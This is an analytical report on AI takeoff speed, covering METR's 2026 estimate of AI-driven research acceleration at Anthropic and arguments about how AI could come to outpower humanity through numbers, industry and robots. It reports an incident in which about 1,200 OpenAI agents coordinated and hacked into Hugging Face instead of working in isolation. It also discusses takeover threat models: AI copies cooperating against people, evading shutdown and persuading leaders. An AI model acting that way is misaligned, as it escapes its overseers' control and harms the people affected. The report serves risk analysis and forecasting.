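Current progress may already depend heavily on spending. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. However, METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. If the supply of chips limits research, the length of a takeoff will depend on how quickly people can build chip factories, power supplies and data centres. That usually takes years, and developers don't always get permission. In the United States, local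 opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

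## How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could examine Anthropic's internal records, whereas most earlier estimates relied on public models or on researchers' impressions of their own productivity. But METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks at one company, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

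### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic supplied internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a few items, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

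The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. thezvi concedes that without the unreleased models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its usual pace.

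Suppose a capability score had been rising by ten points a year and then rose by 19 the next year. The extra nine points could come from a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace. After a one-time jump, later models should go back to gaining ten points a year. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting increase look more plausible.

### The capability index

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing progress over several years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. An index can combine many benchmarks by giving each task a difficulty and each model an ability on the same scale. The standard statistical formula for doing this is

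chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ability − difficulty)))

where k measures how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model two units above that level succeeds 88% of the time. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, the calculation can put old and new models on one scale even if few tests are informative about both.

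AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison, in which Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The confidence interval understates the total uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Test results show fairly clearly which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. Recent gains are larger if the hardest tasks are further apart than METR's main analysis assumes, and smaller if they are closer together. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9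 times, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. In the example above, if the earlier rate had been a more typical 12 points a year instead of ten, the later gain of 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.6.

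The index alone therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration. METR's overall judgment of about a factor of two also rests on evidence it could not publish, and even with that evidence its team did not fully agree.

### Tasks that are easy to check

AECI favours tasks with clear answers, because benchmarks can grade those. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, Todd's best guess is that AECI, Anthropic's index, contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. Todd thinks coding and agent skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. If so, AECI is a reasonable measure of the abilities that speed up research, but a poor measure of how close AI is to outdoing people at everything.

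Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be useful. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, describes a March 2026 study of AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

This alone doesn't make the acceleration smaller. If half of all passing solutions were unusable both before and after October 2025, useful output would have sped up as much as the scores did. The estimate would be too high only if models had improved more at passing tests than at the work itself. METR also saw some evidence of the opposite error, noting in the opening of its report (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that growth in AECI has at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

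### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, but one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A new method could also explain the faster progress. Epoch AI earlier tested whether progress on four measures of capability had sped up. It fitted both straight and increasingly steep curves to past data and compared how well they predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That kind of acceleration doesn't require AI to do any research. Reasoning models appeared before October 2025, so they were already part of the earlier rate in METR's comparison and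 can't easily explain a doubling after that date, but a more recent method could have had a similar effect.

METR judged that such causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution then grew. By October 2026, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers this number uncertain. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

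The 80% makes it possible to estimate the AI-attributed acceleration, the factor by which AI's own contribution raises the pace of progress above its historical rate. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor is

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

Starting from the 1.9 in the benchmark analysis gives 1.7. Starting instead from 1.3 or 3, the values that would not have surprised METR, gives 1.2 or 2.6, respectively.

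Researchers told METR that AI lets them try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. People still directed most of this work, although METR heard of early signs that AI was working more autonomously on some parts of model training.

Before looking at the evidence, METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. New ideas become harder to find, and progress depends on growth in computing power, so doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, which may have been AI labour. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

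### Redactions and Anthropic's own figures

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

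Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its analysis in the coming weeks.

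Both organisations have some conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to models for its research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. In the private version, Anthropic said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public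 document understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic has also set thresholds for how much AI may speed up its research before it has to take further precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning.

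### Why feeling 12 times as productive doesn't make research 12 times as fast

In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates come from informal Slack polls in which employees voted by adding emoji to a message. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

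Even if every answer were accurate, the company's research would not go 12 times as fast, because the overall gain is limited by the steps that AI doesn't speed up (Amdahl's law). If a researcher needs two days to set up an experiment that then runs for three, doing the setup 12 times as fast makes the whole experiment only about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could start other experiments while waiting, but those would need chips that colleagues with the same AI tools would also want.

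People also tend to do their most valuable work first. If an analyst used to make one chart a day and can now make 12, the first probably matters most. The other 11 may be useful without making the analyst's conclusions 12 times better. Similarly, a researcher who can test 12 ideas instead of one will include some that previously didn't seem worth the trouble.

A rough calculation shows how much of a twelvefold gain might survive at the level of the whole company. It uses three assumptions from the models described earlier. Labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, software progress rises in proportion to research effort, and half of all progress comes from software. The other half comes from more and better chips, and AI doesn't speed it up. Then

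research effort = 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3 times as much

overall pace = (2.3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 1.6 times as fast

If labour instead accounts for half of research effort, the overall pace is about 2.2 times as fast. So employees could be right that they are 12 times as productive even if METR is right that the models are improving twice as fast.

Under the same assumptions, METR's estimate that AI raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.8 would require AI to raise research effort by a factor of 2.6. If labour accounts for a third of effort, employees would have to be almost 18 times as productive, which is more than even they claim. If labour accounts for half, they would have to be just under seven times as productive. So if METR is right about AI's contribution, either labour accounts for more than a third of effort or software accounts for more than half of progress.

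The amount of code people write is a more objective measure than their impressions, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared programs as they did before AI. In a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that this implies more than a twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents. Twofold is far below eightfold, but it is a lower bound and excludes help with anything other than code.

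METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In May 2026, it published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, because too few people had answered the survey, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

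METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Its own November findings support this, since Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled while people were still in charge of nearly all the work.

### Trials with software developers

The most reliable way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to randomly assign which tasks people may use it for. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. On average, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so it is now mainly useful as evidence that people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong.

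METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the results were unreliable because many developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those developers probably benefited most from AI, so their absence would make it look less useful than it was.

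If AI halves the working time of five developers and doesn't change it for another five, the average saving is 25%. If four of the developers who benefit drop out, the average saving among the remaining six is only about 8%.

Becker and colleagues identify two other problems. They had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have changed who took part. And some developers had several AI agents working at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regarded the data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

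A better trial could measure how much faster developers complete a given task with AI, but not how much AI speeds up AI research overall. That also depends on how many of the company's tasks AI can help with and whether the extra work leads to better models. Trials will also become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer researchers will be willing to work without it.

### What the companies measure

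According to separate Anthropic figures from September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

Davidson's formula for automation implies that research would be at least 1.35 times as fast if AI took over 26% of the tasks. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is higher, but it is compatible with the formula because AI also helps with work that people lead. The speed-up could also be smaller than 1.35 times if Claude mainly leads tasks that would have taken people little time or that they would have skipped.

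The company also reports speed-ups in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Haiku figure and METR's therefore come from similar data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

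OpenAI measures the size of the tasks its AI can handle. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A system can meet this definition without speeding up research much if people spend a lot of time checking its work or rarely need to hand over such tasks. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field.

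Another test is whether experts accept AI's research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the study tested judgment and open-ended work, which the capability index mostly leaves out.

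These results can look contradictory, but most of them describe different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | Points gained per year on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Work that is hard to check |
| Anthropic's automation measure | Share of AI research that Claude leads | 26% | How much faster the research goes |
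| Merged code | Code per contributor per day | 8 times as much | The value of the extra code |
| Slack polls | Employees' impressions of their own output | About 12 times as much | Delays outside their own work |
| OpenAI's research intern | Length of tasks AI can do under direction | A few days | The time people spend directing and checking |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether experts accept AI's research | Neither of two results | Partial help to human researchers |
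| METR's 2025 trial | Time per programming task | 19% longer | Tools released since mid-2025 |

Only the first row measures how fast models improve, so it is the most relevant to takeoff speed, but it can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. The other rows measure AI's contribution more directly, but nobody has a tested way to convert those measurements into an effect on how fast models improve.

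### What forecasters concluded

METR's finding surprised many people who follow the subject. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi changed his own mind only slightly, because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. He considers METR's result several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

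In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making AI research 1.7 times as fast, about what METR's benchmark result and its 80% figure imply. The project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. If both happened on that schedule, the step from automated AI research to expert-level ability in nearly every field would take less than a year.

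Such forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise. If it stayed at twice the historical rate, progress that would once have taken six years would still take three. A factor of 1.7 is well below the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 assumed for the superhuman coder, and further below the 25-fold speed-up it assumed for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It shows that AI can speed up research noticeably before it replaces researchers, but it is little guide to how steeply the speed-up would grow after that.

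Benjamin Todd also appears to have changed his mind. In the spring, he doubted that AI use was causing a large acceleration. After METR's report, he extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. For comparison, a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

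The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share was 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches about half in February 2027 and 100% around February 2028. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a technology often does, it reaches 92% by February 2027. The last few per cent may take much longer than either curve suggests, because they could include the choices of research direction that are hardest for AI.

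Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research, based on her reading of the report and the company's safety policy. Her conclusion depends on how one interprets the policy as well as on the evidence.

The same report also supports a more sceptical reading. Lorica considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how far it applies to more complex, real-world work. Brinsa observes that even after an experiment gives a clear answer, the researcher still faces the harder decision of what to try next. If AI has mainly removed the delay in programming experiments, the speed-up could level off once programming no longer slows research. Further gains would then have to come from better research taste or more chips.

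The redactions make this hard for outsiders to judge now, but they will be able to test it by how fast later models improve. If AI's help is still increasing, the models that follow those in METR's analysis should improve at more than twice the earlier rate. If Anthropic gained mostly from hiring, one new method or removing a single bottleneck, the pace should stay near double the earlier rate or fall.

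## From superhuman research to more power than humanity

Faster AI research produces better models, but even a model that outthinks every scientist needs people or machines to run its experiments and build what it designs. How soon AI could become more powerful than humanity depends on how much physical work that would take and how fast it could be done.

### Arguments that little building would be necessary

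Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems would win if they tried to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether they would want to.

His argument has four premises. AI can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. There are enormous numbers of AI copies, and the number keeps growing as they earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on fewer. The copies cooperate against people. And they can secure enough computing power that people can't switch them all off.

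Karnofsky makes the same kind of estimate of the number of AI copies as the worked example, but gets several hundred million instead of 5.8 million. Several hundred million is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, but only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, so the copies would have to multiply ten- to twentyfold to match it. Starting from 5.8 million would take about six more doublings.

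Karnofsky assumes cooperation for the sake of argument. There is some evidence that copies of a model can coordinate when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. Agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

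The premise about switching AI off has the least support. Karnofsky accepts that human control of the servers would make things harder for AIs, but thinks a large population of them would probably get around it. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

Karnofsky doesn't say how long any of this would take. But if he is right, it could take less time than AI needs to become superintelligent, because AI would only have to become numerous and well supplied.

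In an essay on Planned Obsolescence from the time of GPT-4, Davidson guesses that AI could improve enough to overthrow humanity easily less than a year after it matches human experts at AI research. He contrasts this with Scott Alexander's suggestion that people imagine AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and "world-killers" in the 2040s. Both expect continuous progress and disagree only about its pace.

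Davidson's estimate assumes that an enormous automated workforce would produce vastly superhuman systems within a year, and that those systems could use whatever equipment exists by then to overpower people. His models of AI research support the first assumption, but he gives no separate argument for the second. He also says companies could choose not to use AI to speed up AI research. He thinks they are more likely to hold back if they have made specific, verifiable commitments in advance.

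Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues that humanity could lose control before AI has any visible effect on economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be an extended period in practice, with people gradually losing influence over the future.

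The abilities that speed up the economy may differ from those that bring about a point of no return, and they may take effect at different speeds. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them throughout the economy, but an AI that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. New products need factories and customers, which can take years to get, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to defeat anyone if it could persuade the people in charge that those calling for more safeguards were worrying too much.

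Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent for power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing along its old trend, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He admits the analogy is far from perfect. The conquests also took about two centuries, so they don't show that power can shift quickly.

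Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates, though it could also come at the same time or years later. If there is even a chance that it comes first, people who rely on Christiano's test of economic doublings could feel safe until it is too late to act.

### Years of technological progress per year

Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she takes the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress at that pace would happen in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields.

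People who expect a fast takeoff think physical technology would hardly change for some months while AI improved its own software. Then, within months, weeks or even days, AI would produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, AI can't improve itself quickly until robots also do the physical work of making chips and building data centres. Physical progress would speed up earlier and more gradually, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. She suspects most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or to need AI just to keep its present pace.

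At today's pace, a country six months ahead in AI would be six months ahead in technology. If each year brought 100 years of progress, it would be 50 years ahead, and if each year brought 400, it would be 200 years ahead. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably let one country impose its will on all the others.

The measure is hard to apply to inventions that don't exist yet, because nobody knows how long people would have taken to make them. An average across fields could also hide large differences. In one year, AI might make decades of progress in robotics but much less in drug research, which has to wait for patients to respond.

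### Factories that build more factories

Most estimates of physical takeoff start with how fast industry could copy itself. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects industrial growth to speed up in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and fully autonomous factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with present technology. Finally, extremely small machines would build almost any structure that physics allows. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*

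The estimate of one doubling a year has the best support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated it from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelworks needs ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes more steel. Binder followed these purchases through the whole supply chain to work out how fast a given stock of factories and equipment could produce another like it.

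In today's economy, nobody would be available to work in the second set of factories. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work and that robots cost little compared with wages. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes no new inventions. Output doubles about once a year if the owners reinvest everything, and every 20 months if they reinvest half.

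The methods in Binder's tables suit a world where labour is expensive. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he estimates that output could double every four to eight months if factories changed how they used existing technology. Some old methods would be worth reviving once robots made labour cheap. A 1947 steelworks, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton.

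An economy couldn't reach these rates immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* explains that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little of the machinery and metal that industry needs to expand. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two years to double again.

RAND, a US research institute, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and got a far smaller effect. It found that using AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to growth of 2% a year, that would double output in about 12 years. Binder's calculation starts after machines have replaced all labour, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder observed that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

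### From a million robots to 3.6 billion

Suppose AI controls a million robots, each able to do one person's physical work. To match the world's 3.6 billion workers, the number of robots must grow 3,600-fold, which takes about 12 doublings. That would take 12 years at one doubling a year, or three years at one every three months. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 20% less time than the last, the total is about 4.7 years. A robot that works day and night puts in about as many hours as four people, which saves two doublings.

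The first million would also take time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots that could do most manual work caused a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

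New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went into other machines. On these figures, reaching the first million robots would probably add at least two years to the example.

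Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superhuman AI might speed up the expansion. But even during the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing.

AI would need far fewer than 3.6 billion robots to win a conflict, however. The example is an estimate of when machines could do all the world's physical work, and people might have lost control of them long before then.

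### Experiments, supply chains, energy and permission

Chan and colleagues accept that AI might not speed up technology much, even if it is superhuman at everything. Experiments take time, specialised materials need their own supply chains, and regulators may have to approve the results.

Building time matters more as growth gets faster. Binder illustrates this with a simple model, which can take the form

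g = a × e^(−gT)

where g is the growth rate, a is how much new equipment each unit of existing equipment produces in a year, and T is the delay before the new equipment starts work. If a is 2 and there is no delay, equipment doubles every 4.2 months. With a delay of six months, it doubles every 7.3 months. Making the equipment twice as productive then shortens the doubling time only to 4.9 months, instead of halving it.

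Chips could also be a bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, one reader doubted that manufacturers could double production of the most advanced chips every year with today's technology. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. Doubling a very complex industry could take a long time even if it adds little to total costs.

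Energy would probably slow growth without stopping it. Binder assumes a robot uses about one kilowatt, so 3.6 billion of them running continuously would need about 3,600 gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as the world generates now. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. If the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, he thinks each doubling would take closer to two years than one.

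Binder thinks governments could also delay an industrial explosion by refusing permission, but would struggle to prevent one, because any country that allowed it would become much richer. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says that people who expect slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm are looking only at the most cautious users of AI. It cites the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it afterwards.

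Releasing a chatbot is much easier than building a factory, which needs land, a connection to the electricity grid and often the consent of its neighbours. The chatbot example shows that some companies will take risks with AI, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they could build factories.

If people worked for it, an AI could affect the physical world on the day it became available, without waiting for robots. Karnofsky argues that AIs with the skills of scientists, engineers and financial traders could earn a lot of money and win human allies. In the first of Forethought's stages, people would work in existing factories under AI's direction, and most of them might see it as an ordinary job. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI would need little more than the support of a few leaders it had persuaded.

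People can't work around every delay, though. Hiring more technicians doesn't make a running experiment finish sooner. And as long as AI depends on human workers, they can refuse, make mistakes or report what they see. The physical limits are strong reasons to expect AI to take years to build an industry larger than humanity's, but much weaker reasons to expect it to take years to gain control of existing industry.

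### When AI-equipped defenders could keep up

People and institutions would have AI too, and Chan and colleagues expect it to help defenders more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders with good AI could keep pace. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

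Defence also requires that at least some powerful AIs reliably act on people's behalf. Many people expect rival companies and governments to prevent any one of them from taking over. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs on every side cooperate against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Kokotajlo thinks people could lose even if the AIs didn't cooperate, since European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other.

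If AI stays under human control, the balance between countries depends on how fast they are growing. When production doubles every D months, a head start of L months multiplies a country's relative production by 2^(L/D). In Binder's example, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times the production. The table assumes that countries grow at the same rate once they start and that the followers can't copy the leader.

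| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month head start | Head start needed to catch up with rivals ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 40 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 10 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

At Binder's rate of one doubling of production a year, a lead of a few months makes little difference. The lead becomes decisive if production doubles every month or so, or if the leader uses AI to develop much better weapons that existing factories can make.

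A lead can also widen. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, considers economies that grow faster the larger they are. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it has 86% of world output. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60%.

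Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that, and he thinks AI could bring the United States alone past half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%.

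The balance might hold mainly because other countries can copy the leader's technology. Imitating an invention is easier than making it, and many of the workers and factories that AI would direct are outside the country that developed it. In one of Davidson's examples, an American AI helps workers in a German factory build robots, so Germany ends up with the robots and much of the knowledge. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

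A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep if AI did all the research, because no human would know the important details or be able to leak them, and no human spy could get inside. The commenter believes even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

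Those exceptions matter because a country that leads only in AI research doesn't yet have a larger army or more factories than its rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could encourage rivals to strike first. The lead is therefore most useful if the country can turn it into military power before its rivals realise how large the lead is.

The country with the best AI may not be the one that builds fastest. If an American company were six months ahead of its Chinese rivals but needed two years to build a robot factory, and the rivals needed only nine months, the rivals would open theirs first. The American company might keep part of its lead by converting an existing car plant, which Denain and Rivière estimate takes six to ten months.
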